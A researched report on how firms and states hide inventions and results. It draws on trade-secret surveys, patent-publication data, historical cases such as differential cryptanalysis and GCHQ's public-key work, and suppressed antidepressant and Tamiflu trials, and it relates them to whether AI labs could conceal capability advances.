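The early US surveys covered only manufacturing. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) used a US Census Bureau survey that sampled more than 40,000 businesses of all kinds each year from 2008 to 2015. Among US firms with at least five employees, 14% considered trade secrets somewhat or very important, and 5% said the same of ordinary patents. These figures are low because few businesses invent anything, and only about 6% reported any R&D. In the raw sample, where a much larger share of companies do R&D, the figures were 52% for trade secrets and 35% for patents.

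The gap was especially wide in information technology, a group that includes software publishers. There, 38% of firms considered trade secrets important, while 15% said the same of patents. In the life sciences, where patents work well, the figures were 63% and 53%.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that firms that value one kind of legal protection tend to value the others. A company with many patents may therefore hold many secrets too.

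More recent official figures also rank secrecy above patents. About 45% of companies that performed or funded R&D in 2022 considered trade secrets very important, while 28% said so of ordinary patents, according to *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering. In the 2018 table, the figures were 52% and 31%. Both fell, so these data give no sign that firms turned from patents to secrecy between 2018 and 2022.

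These US government surveys leave lead time out of their questions about importance. They show that companies value trade secrets more than patents, but not that companies value secrecy most. In most surveys that included lead time, respondents rated it at least as highly as secrecy for protecting products.

### Training methods and finished models

None of these surveys covered frontier AI labs, but they suggest that secrecy is more attractive when an invention is a process rather than a product, when rivals could easily copy it once they saw it, and when patents in the field are weak. All three are true of the methods an AI lab uses to train a model.

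A training method is a process in the surveys' sense, because customers use the finished model and never see how the lab made it. Once somebody has explained a method that took months of experiments to find, a competitor may need only days to try it. A patent would be hard to enforce, since the competitor would use the method inside its own data centre. A chemical researcher told Cohen and colleagues that his company hesitates to patent a process if copying would be hard to detect.

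Staff are the weak point in secrecy, because an engineer who moves to another lab takes what she knows with her. Managers in the Yale survey thought hiring from a rival was about as good a way to learn its processes as studying its products. Companies try to prevent this with contracts. In 2021, 28% of US manufacturers had nondisclosure agreements or noncompete clauses, while 21% had trade secrets and 8% had ordinary patents, according to NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*.

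A model that a lab sells is a product, and the lab has to tell customers what it can do. But if customers reach the model over the internet and never receive a copy, it is harder to reverse-engineer than a pump. Competitors can still test it and may train their own models on its answers. Even so, it is easier for such a lab than for most of the manufacturers in these surveys to advertise a capability while keeping the details secret.

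An internal AI model falls somewhere between a product and a process. If a lab uses it to write code and run experiments, the model is like a machine that a manufacturer builds for its own factory. The lab has no customers to win over, and no outsider handles the model. The managers' answers about processes then fit it better than their answers about products, though it would become a product once the lab sold it. The comparison is imperfect because a new casting method would probably excite investors less than a much more capable AI model.

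It is less clear that a fast-moving field favours secrecy. The reason to expect it is that a patent is worth little if the technology is out of date before the patent is granted, but the Yale managers rated this problem only about 3.4 out of 7, well below the ease of inventing around a patent. Software start-ups in a 2008 survey that Hall and colleagues describe mostly avoided patents, but they rated cost a bigger obstacle than disclosure and considered lead time their best protection.

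Lead time and secrecy are hard to separate. A company that wants to be first usually keeps quiet until launch, when everyone learns that the product exists. Companies that rely on speed may therefore keep their products secret only briefly, while secrets about methods can last longer. In 84 of 129 lines of business in the Yale survey, the typical manager thought that a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented process. In most lines of business, managers also thought that no more than five firms could duplicate such a process.

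### Protecting an invention is not the same as hiding it

All these figures depend on what managers chose to report. Mezzanotti and Simcoe checked the answers about patents and found that firms that called patents important did obtain more of them. The answers about secrecy can't be checked this way because there is no public register of secrets.

The answers also depend on who responds. Hall and colleagues describe a survey of companies' in-house intellectual property lawyers in which half named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property and only 12% named trade secrets. R&D managers had usually ranked trade secrets above patents. Lawyers who work on patents every day may overrate them, and researchers who dislike the paperwork may underrate them.

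In a comment published with the paper by Levin and colleagues, the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that managers may use the rating scale differently, so one manager's 5 might mean the same as another's 4 or 6. When he analyzed the Yale data, secrecy ratings differed little between industries after he accounted for disagreement among individual managers. Small differences between industries therefore don't deserve much attention.

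The Carnegie Mellon survey's percentages are easier to interpret, but they weight every innovation equally. Cohen and colleagues noted that a mechanism could protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations and still protect 90% of their total value. Anyone worried about hidden capability advances cares most about a few very large ones, and the figure for those could be quite different from an average over hundreds of minor improvements.

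The most serious limit is that the surveys covered how firms protect their inventions, not whether outsiders know about them. Managers in the Carnegie Mellon survey said secrecy was effective for half of their product innovations. Companies develop products to sell them, so outsiders would almost certainly have heard of these products eventually. The managers probably meant that their firms had kept quiet until launch or had withheld some details afterwards.

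Some firms publish part of an invention to block a rival's patent, as in Ponce's model, and keep the rest secret. Managers told Cohen and colleagues that they did this when they doubted they could get a useful patent but feared somebody else might get one.

The answers about processes are more consistent with complete concealment than the answers about products, but the surveys did not distinguish a method unknown outside the company from one the company publicized in its annual report. They also covered only advances, not evidence that a product was harmful.

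The economist Edwin Mansfield came closer to measuring a disclosure lag in a 1985 study that Levin and colleagues cite. He asked firms in ten industries how long it took rivals to learn the nature and operation of a new product. In nine of the ten, the typical answer was six to twelve months.

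## What patent records and past cases show about hidden inventions

Patent offices record when each application arrives and when they publish it, so researchers can measure how long an invention stayed hidden instead of relying on managers' opinions. In surveys, managers usually rank secrecy above patents. But most inventors who apply for a patent publish early, even when the law would let them wait.

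### Who kept patent applications secret

Until late 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, so it never published applications that were rejected or withdrawn. Most other countries already published applications 18 months after filing. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced the same rule for US applications filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm small inventors. Congress added an exception that let applicants who did not seek a patent abroad ask the office to keep their application secret until it granted the patent.

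The exception could extend secrecy by years. Half of the US patents filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to issue, and a tenth took more than 61, according to *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022). Opting out therefore added at least 43 months of secrecy for the slowest tenth.

Few applicants opted out of having their applications published after 18 months. About 978,000 applications filed between the date the law took effect and the end of 2005 had become patents by mid-2012. Roughly half of the applicants also sought protection abroad, so they could not opt out. Among the rest, about 15% chose secrecy, which is around 7% of the total. Large US companies in computing and communications opted out more often than most, in about 23% of the cases where they had the choice, compared with about 6% for large US chemical companies.

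The inventions that applicants kept secret tended to be their less important ones, judging by how often later patents cited them. Among patents filed in 2001, those kept secret until grant received an average of 7.8 citations within ten years, compared with 11.0 for US-only patents published before grant. Late publication leaves less time to collect citations, but a gap remains when the count starts at publication and includes only citations added by patent examiners. The pattern was strongest among small US inventors. Of the 198 patents they owned in the most-cited 1%, they had kept only one secret until grant.

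The evidence on large US companies, which are more like the leading AI labs, is mixed. Their secret applications also attracted fewer citations than their published ones. But patent holders must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and after seven and a half years large companies were still paying for 86% of the patents they had kept secret, compared with 76% of those they had let the office publish early. These companies may have hidden inventions that were worth more to them, even though other inventors built on those inventions less.

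Publishing a patent application early helps the inventor by showing investors and possible customers that the invention exists. Under the 1999 law, it also lets the owner claim royalties, once the patent is granted, from anyone who used a substantially identical invention after publication. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, a study of licensing deals in the biomedical industry, found that after the law took effect, companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner. An inventor who publishes a method without seeking a patent gets the publicity but no right to royalties.

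These figures cover only people who applied for a patent, and so agreed to publish if they succeeded. Inventors who most wanted secrecy would not have applied. Others applied but gave up before the office granted a patent. Of about 514,000 abandoned applications from the same years, 9.3%, or roughly 48,000, had opted for secrecy, and the office never published them.

### What other inventors did with earlier publication

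To measure the effect of earlier publication, Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 US patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. The European office had been publishing applications after 18 months since 1977, so the US law made only the US twin public earlier. If the technology had simply become more popular, citations to both twins should have risen.

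After the law took effect, citations to the US patents rose by 14.7% relative to their twins over the ten years after publication. The time to a US patent's first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that fewer people were unknowingly working on the same thing. Companies that had faced longer delays in their fields, and so gained more from the change, increased their R&D spending. Speeding up publication by about 16 more months was associated with a 4% rise in spending.

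Hegde and colleagues reported in their working paper that the law brought publication forward by about two years on average, and by about 1.5 years in the version they published in 2023. The effect is striking because the European office was already publishing the same inventions. Many American inventors evidently did not notice an invention until their own patent office published it. A company can therefore disclose an advance where few of the people who need to know about it will look.

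Before the law changed, the most important inventions also tended to stay hidden longest. *Forced Out of the Closet*, which used US patents from 1976 to 1996, found that major inventions took longer to get through the patent office. The office didn't publish applications until it had finished examining them, so an invention could stay hidden without anyone choosing secrecy.

### Inventions that nobody patented

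The economic historian Petra Moser studied inventions that were never patented by using the catalogues of world's fairs, where exhibitors showed new technology whether or not they had patented it. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) covers 7,219 British and American innovations from four fairs held between 1851 and 1915, most of them from the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition in London.

Only 11% of the British exhibits and 15% of the American exhibits in 1851 had patents. The rates were similar even though a patent cost up to about $37,000 in Britain and about $618 in the United States, in 2000 dollars. Rates differed much more between industries, with British inventors patenting 30% of their manufacturing machines but only 5% of their chemicals.

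Moser argues that competitors could copy a machine once they had seen it, but could not work out how a rival had made a dye. European dyers, for example, long failed to reproduce madder red, which dye makers in the Indus Valley produced in some 30 secret steps. Chemists could more easily identify what was in a rival's product as chemical analysis improved, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869. None of the American chemical exhibits had a patent in 1851, but 16% did in 1893 and 18% in 1915.

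Six million visitors saw the exhibits in 1851, patented or not, but some exhibitors hid their methods. A firm from Jutland, in Denmark, displayed paper glazed by a machine it had built but did not bring the machine. Other inventors may have avoided the fairs altogether to protect their secrets, in which case the true share of inventions with patents was even lower than Moser's figures. Better chemistry helps outsiders uncover a secret only when they can get a sample, so it would not have exposed a machine that never left the factory.

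Thomas Hancock tried to protect such a machine. In 1820 he invented the "masticator", which recycled rubber scraps left over from making gloves and suspenders. He concealed it carefully and swore his workers to silence. The secret lasted until 1832, and competitors then copied the machine almost immediately.

### Stronger trade-secret law and what companies tell investors

Modern companies can protect their secrets through the courts as well as by oath. US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened trade secret protection, in different years from the 1980s onwards. In *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, Glaeser (2018) used these differences in timing to study what companies do when secrecy becomes more attractive. He measured their reliance on trade secrets in two ways, from statements in their annual reports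 and from later lawsuits.

Glaeser found that companies became less transparent overall when they came to rely more on trade secrets. They disclosed less information that rivals could use, though they volunteered more of the kind rivals could not use.

Two studies of a different legal change fit this pattern. Some state courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a judge stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead her to use her old employer's secrets. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) found that companies then revealed less about who their customers were, especially in industries where new competitors were a serious threat. But *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that managers forecast earnings more often and further ahead.

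An investor who judged openness by the number of announcements could therefore have thought a company was becoming more open when it was becoming less so. But these studies measure what companies tell investors, and customers' names are very different from a new technology. The studies show that managers respond to proprietary costs in the direction theory predicts, but not that any of them hid a major invention.

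### Secrecy by government order

A state can also impose secrecy on inventors who want to publish. In July 1940 Congress authorized the US patent office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. From 1941, those who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 applications. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

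Officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Small inventors did the reverse under the 1999 law. The difference makes sense because the officials were worried about the enemy and didn't need to find investors or customers.

Gross could study the effects of secrecy because the government lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years by then, while one from 1945 had been secret for only a few months. After allowing for differences between fields and years, Gross found that among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap was clearest for citations from patents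 filed three or four years later and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, although later inventors returned to the ideas.

Companies that received many orders were also less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Some may have stopped research in those fields, while others may have continued it without applying for patents.

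The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross identified 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from non-secret ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in both patents and books once the government lifted the orders. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest US chemical maker.

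Gross's test looked only at printed words, so it could not have detected secrets that got out in other ways, such as through spies. He also left out patents from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and those stayed secret for much longer. Still, the study shows that thousands of significant inventions can stay out of public view for years when the penalties are severe. Secrecy orders are far rarer in peacetime. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 of them among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

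### Three advances that stayed hidden

Individual cases give a better idea of how companies and agencies conceal capabilities and how outsiders eventually find out.

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data, around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers. The attacker scrambles pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results, which can reveal the key. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy, who reports that the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking agency, asked IBM to keep the technique secret.

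IBM's designers built defences against differential cryptanalysis into the DES cipher without explaining them. Outsiders could see the cipher's central tables of numbers but not the reasons for them, and some suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness. Then Biham and Shamir (1990) independently discovered the attack and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. It could break a reduced version of DES, with 8 of its 16 rounds of scrambling, in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full version was much harder to break, and its tables resisted the attack much more strongly than random ones would have.

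This suggested that IBM had already known about the technique. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed it in 1994, when he published the original design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of specially chosen messages to break the full cipher this way. IBM had kept the attack secret for 16 years and its own knowledge of it for 20. The people who suspected a flaw had noticed IBM's silence but misread it, because IBM was concealing how well the cipher resisted this attack.

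The second advance, public-key cryptography, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it now protects most online payments. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of it secret. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 along with a method like Williamson's, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997.

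In both cases, outsiders learned about the technique years before they learned who already had it. A bank choosing a cipher mainly needed to know that the technique existed, but a government judging how far ahead another country's codebreakers were would also have needed to know that they had discovered it earlier. It could not have learned that from the academics' rediscovery.

The third case involves a company acting for its own reasons. Google designed the tensor processing unit, or TPU, a chip for running neural networks, and began using it in its data centres in 2015. It announced the chip in May 2016, saying that it had been using TPUs for more than a year. Two months earlier, AlphaGo, a Google program that ran on these chips, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Millions watched the match without knowing about the chip, just as visitors had seen the glazed paper from Jutland without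 knowing about the machine that made it. Google's engineers published a detailed description in 2017, reporting that the chip ran neural networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of its day. Google began renting TPUs to outside customers in 2018.

The table compares these cases with Hancock's machine.

| Advance | Who hid it | Hidden from | How it came out | Disclosure lag |
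|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masticator | Firm (Hancock) | 1820 | Secret exposed in 1832, then copied | 12 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Firm (IBM), at a state's request | 1974 | Academics rediscovered it in 1990; IBM confirmed in 1994 | 16 years for the technique, 20 for IBM's knowledge |
| Public-key cryptography | State (GCHQ) | 1970–1974 | Academics rediscovered it in 1976–1977; GCHQ confirmed in 1997 | 2 to 6 years for the ideas, 23 to 27 for GCHQ's knowledge |
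| Tensor processing unit | Firm (Google) | 2015 | Google announced it in 2016 | Just over a year |

The longest secrets in the table involved intelligence agencies, which had nothing to sell and whose staff faced legal penalties for talking. Google's lag was much shorter and close to the six to twelve months that Mansfield's firms reported for new products. One chip is not enough to establish a pattern, but it is the only modern case here in which a company decided by itself when to disclose.

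### A secret that silence gave away

During the Second World War, an attempt to hide research on nuclear fission helped reveal it. German chemists reported in early 1939 that they had split the uranium atom, and physicists in several countries rushed to publish on the subject. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop, fearing that Germany would build a bomb. A French team published anyway that spring, but in 1940 American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back papers on fission.

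In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, but their report in an American journal drew no response. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov looked through the foreign physics journals at a university library in Voronezh. He found nothing new on fission, and the leading American researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

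The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn. Flerov's letter may have made little difference, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since 1941. But his inference was correct, and he had made it from public journals alone.

Flerov could infer secrecy from the lack of fission papers because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and the researchers he knew were working on it had all stopped publishing at about the same time. GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography gave outsiders no such clue, because the agency had never published its research. As in Dye's model, outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding something or had nothing to report.

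The American physicists could have made the gap in their publications harder to spot by continuing to publish dull papers on fission. The companies Glaeser studied did something similar when they gave investors more of the information that rivals could not use, whether or not they meant to disguise what they withheld.

### Counting only the secrets that came out

These cases show that a firm or a state can hide a major advance for years. They don't show how often this happens, because they exclude secrets that never came out, and historians rarely know how many comparable inventions their owners announced immediately.

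The lengths of the known secrets are misleading too. A secret that began in 2015 could appear in the table only if it had ended by 2026, so every entry that began in 2015 or later must have a lag of 11 years or less. Comparing Google's chip with IBM's technique therefore can't show that secrets now last a shorter time, because the comparison leaves out secrets that are still being kept. The way secrets come out also affects which ones historians know about. Academics rediscovered both of the cryptographic techniques, but they are less likely to rediscover something that needs a company's data or computers.

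Records of the wartime secrecy orders come closest to a complete list of hidden inventions, because officials recorded each order when they issued it. Even so, Gross could identify only 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 patent applications placed under these orders, and a quarter of those 8,475 had not become patents by 1979. Two of the applications, both for cryptographic inventions, stayed secret until 2000.

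## What suppressed clinical trials show

Historians of invention can count only the secrets that were later revealed. Medical researchers have better evidence on hidden results because drug regulators know about many trials before the results exist. Researchers can compare the regulators' files with the medical journals to see which results were never published. Most of those results were disappointing, so this evidence mainly shows how companies handle bad news.

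### Why the regulator's files are nearly complete

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must register every trial it intends to use to support its application and state in advance what it will measure and how it will analyze the data. After the trial, it must report the results using those methods and give the FDA the raw data. FDA statisticians then check the analysis.

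The advance statement matters because a trial can measure many things. Suppose researchers compare a drug that does nothing with a placebo, a dummy pill, on 20 unrelated measures. By the usual standard, each measure has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the researchers can choose their main measure after seeing the data, they can present that lucky result as the finding. Naming one or two *primary outcomes* beforehand prevents this.

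The files are less reliable for studies done after a drug goes on sale. In 2012, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) would admit failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA, including data from studies done after the drug went on sale.

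### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known comparison of FDA files with journal articles. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had reviewed drugs for the FDA. His team collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, then searched for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed.

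The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, and 24 negative. Turner and colleagues classed the other 12 as questionable, including some in which the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
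|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 reported as successes, or 94%. Counting unpublished trials, 38 out of 74 succeeded, or 51%. In the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success, the writers highlighted a different, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles omitted the result for the original primary outcome.

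The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an *effect size*, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, those would be benefits of about 2.5 and 3.3 points.

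More of this inflation came from unpublished trials than from articles that overstated their results. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the trials that reached a journal and 0.15 in those that didn't. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the published trials raised it to 0.41.

When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials for each of the 12 drugs, every drug still beat the placebo, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. The team could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing articles or journals rejected them. They also counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in articles covering several trials at once, because they excluded such articles.

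Doctors were like the buyers in Dye's model, who cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. If doctors found no article on a trial, they had no reason to think anyone had run it.

### The newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison of FDA reviews with journal articles for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared in journals as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs.

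The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, which is half the earlier inflation. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But approval depends partly on which doses did well, so that comparison leaves out some of the results that companies had most reason to hide.

The improvement was uneven. Journals had accurately reported all five negative trials of the two drugs approved in 2013. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, approved in 2011, but only the positive ones had appeared in journals.

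The makers of another drug, desvenlafaxine, published two negative trials in a single article that combined their data. The article replaced the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result was positive. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit was small enough to be due to chance. The article didn't mention until the fifth page of its results that neither trial had succeeded by itself.

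### Paroxetine and Study 329

Counts of trials show a pattern, but not what the people involved were thinking. Lawsuits and leaks have revealed more about one trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant made by SmithKline Beecham (later part of GSK) and sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain.

In Study 329, which began in 1994, doctors at 12 North American centres gave 275 adolescents with depression either paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The investigators published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for this age group.

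Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalyzed the trial according to its original plan. After negotiations, GSK gave them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records. Scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was smaller than the 4 points the plan had set as meaningful, and it could easily have been due to chance. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome named in the plan.

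Le Noury and colleagues found the same numbers for the main outcomes as those in the company's own study report, but the two sides disagreed about which outcomes counted. The 2001 article's only significant results came from four measures that were not in the original plan. According to the company's report, its researchers had chosen these measures about two months before they learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time confirming this but did not get one.

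The disagreement about harm concerned how to classify events. The table shows how many patients behaved suicidally or injured themselves.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article and the company's report mostly described these events as "emotional lability", a term that most readers would take to mean mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events while patients were coming off the drug. In groups of this size, chance could easily produce a split of five to one, but would be much less likely to produce a split of eleven to two. The team acknowledged that other researchers might classify a few cases differently, and that it could look biased because doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of its members together.

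### What the company's documents showed

In 1998, before the article appeared, a medical affairs team at SmithKline Beecham wrote a confidential paper on what to do about Study 329 and a second adolescent trial, Study 377, which had also failed. CMAJ (2004), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, obtained a copy. The team thought the results were too weak to support an application for approval in adolescents. It recommended that the company manage the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact", and called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. It planned to present the positive data from Study 329 at a conference that November.

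This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive. The team also wrote that such a statement would damage the drug's general reputation, which may explain why the company cared so much. Worldwide sales of paroxetine were in the billions of dollars, while the New York Attorney General, who sued GSK in 2004, put 2002 US sales for young people's mood disorders at about $55 million.

GSK rejected this reading. A spokeswoman told CMAJ that the team had reached "an inappropriate conclusion" in the memo that did not fit the facts. She said the company had followed the rules on submitting safety data and had informed doctors through posters, abstracts and other publications. Years later, GSK told Le Noury and colleagues that the 2001 article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". But an FDA review found that paroxetine had failed on the primary measures in all three of its controlled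 trials for depression in young people. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the field, GSK had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents and published one.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases over several drugs. It pleaded guilty to selling Paxil with a false and misleading label regarding patients under 18. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that the company helped prepare a misleading journal article and did not make data from two other failed trials available. These allegations went beyond what GSK admitted, and no court ruled on them.

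Le Noury and colleagues described the 2001 article as largely ghostwritten, which its authors deny, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached an expression of concern, a formal notice to readers, in September 2025, 24 years after publication and just after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed his case in March 2026 while the journal was still reviewing the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

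The delay that mattered most to patients was shorter, at about five years. The company's team knew in 1998 that the trials had failed, but Britain's drug regulator didn't tell doctors to avoid prescribing paroxetine to under-18s until June 2003. In the trials that the regulator examined, suicidal behaviour was between 1.5 and 3.2 times as common on the drug as on placebo. Between 1998 and 2003, doctors prescribed paroxetine to teenagers without knowing that the trials had failed. They could do so without approval for that age group because the drug was already on sale for adults.

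### Reboxetine and a sceptical buyer

Hidden data changed the verdict on reboxetine, another antidepressant, which went on sale in several European countries in 1997. About a decade later, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses whether treatments are worth paying for, asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of every trial and permission to publish the results.

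Pfizer did not provide a complete list of trials. IQWiG knew from other publications of at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, and it could not get data on almost two-thirds of them. Its preliminary report therefore concluded that no meaningful assessment was possible. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data, but only under "massive public pressure", according to IQWiG's *Law must prescribe obligation to publish all clinical trials* (2010).

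In *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010), Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues analyzed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. With all the data included, reboxetine was not clearly better than placebo. About 43% of patients on the drug went into remission, compared with 39% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients did worse on reboxetine than on the more common antidepressants it was tested against. The published trials had overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

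Pfizer maintained that reboxetine was "an effective treatment option", according to Fierce Pharma's *Buried data shows Pfizer psych drug 'ineffective'*. Pfizer inherited the problem when it took over the companies that had sponsored 12 of the 13 trials. German officials could not have seen most of this evidence when they approved the drug, because nine of the trials finished after 1997.

IQWiG behaved much like the buyer in Milgrom's model, who assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. It could do this because it had two things an ordinary doctor lacked, a rough idea of how much data was missing and influence over whether German health insurers would pay for the drug.

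### Oseltamivir and the stockpiles

Incomplete publication of trials can mislead governments as well as doctors. In the 2000s many governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. One reason was a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions among patients who took the drug. Most of those trials had never been published in full in a journal.

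Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the full trial reports on its flu drug Tamiflu in 2009 and received them in 2013. In their review, Jefferson and colleagues (2014) found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 days and found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The FDA had long required the drug's label to say that it had not been shown to prevent serious complications of flu. One agency can therefore hold the right data while officials elsewhere buy the drug based on journal articles.

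This case is less clear-cut than reboxetine's. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues reanalyzed individual patients' data from Roche's trials and found fewer hospital admissions among patients who definitely had flu. Roche had given money to the foundation that funded their work. Jefferson's team had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out to have some other illness. Experts could at least argue about this once they had the data.

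### Registration, deadlines and fines

The main remedy has been to make trials public before anyone knows the results. The US government opened an online register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but at first many researchers ignored it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. GSK also agreed, as part of a settlement of New York's lawsuit, to set up a public register with summaries of its trial results.

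In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register many drug and device trials and to post basic results, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The government could fine a sponsor that failed to do so up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay.

Many sponsors missed the legal deadline for reporting trial results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due between early 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% by the end of the study. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018.

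The odds that a company would report its results on time were about three times those for sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities and hospitals. If commercial motives explained most missing results, we would expect companies to do worse. But a drug company has staff whose job is to meet regulators' deadlines, while a university may leave reporting to a researcher who has moved on to another project. Some results therefore go unreported through neglect, which leaves patients just as uninformed as deliberate concealment would.

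The government barely used its power to punish. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. Turner and colleagues reported that more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected by early 2022, and they blamed a lack of political will.

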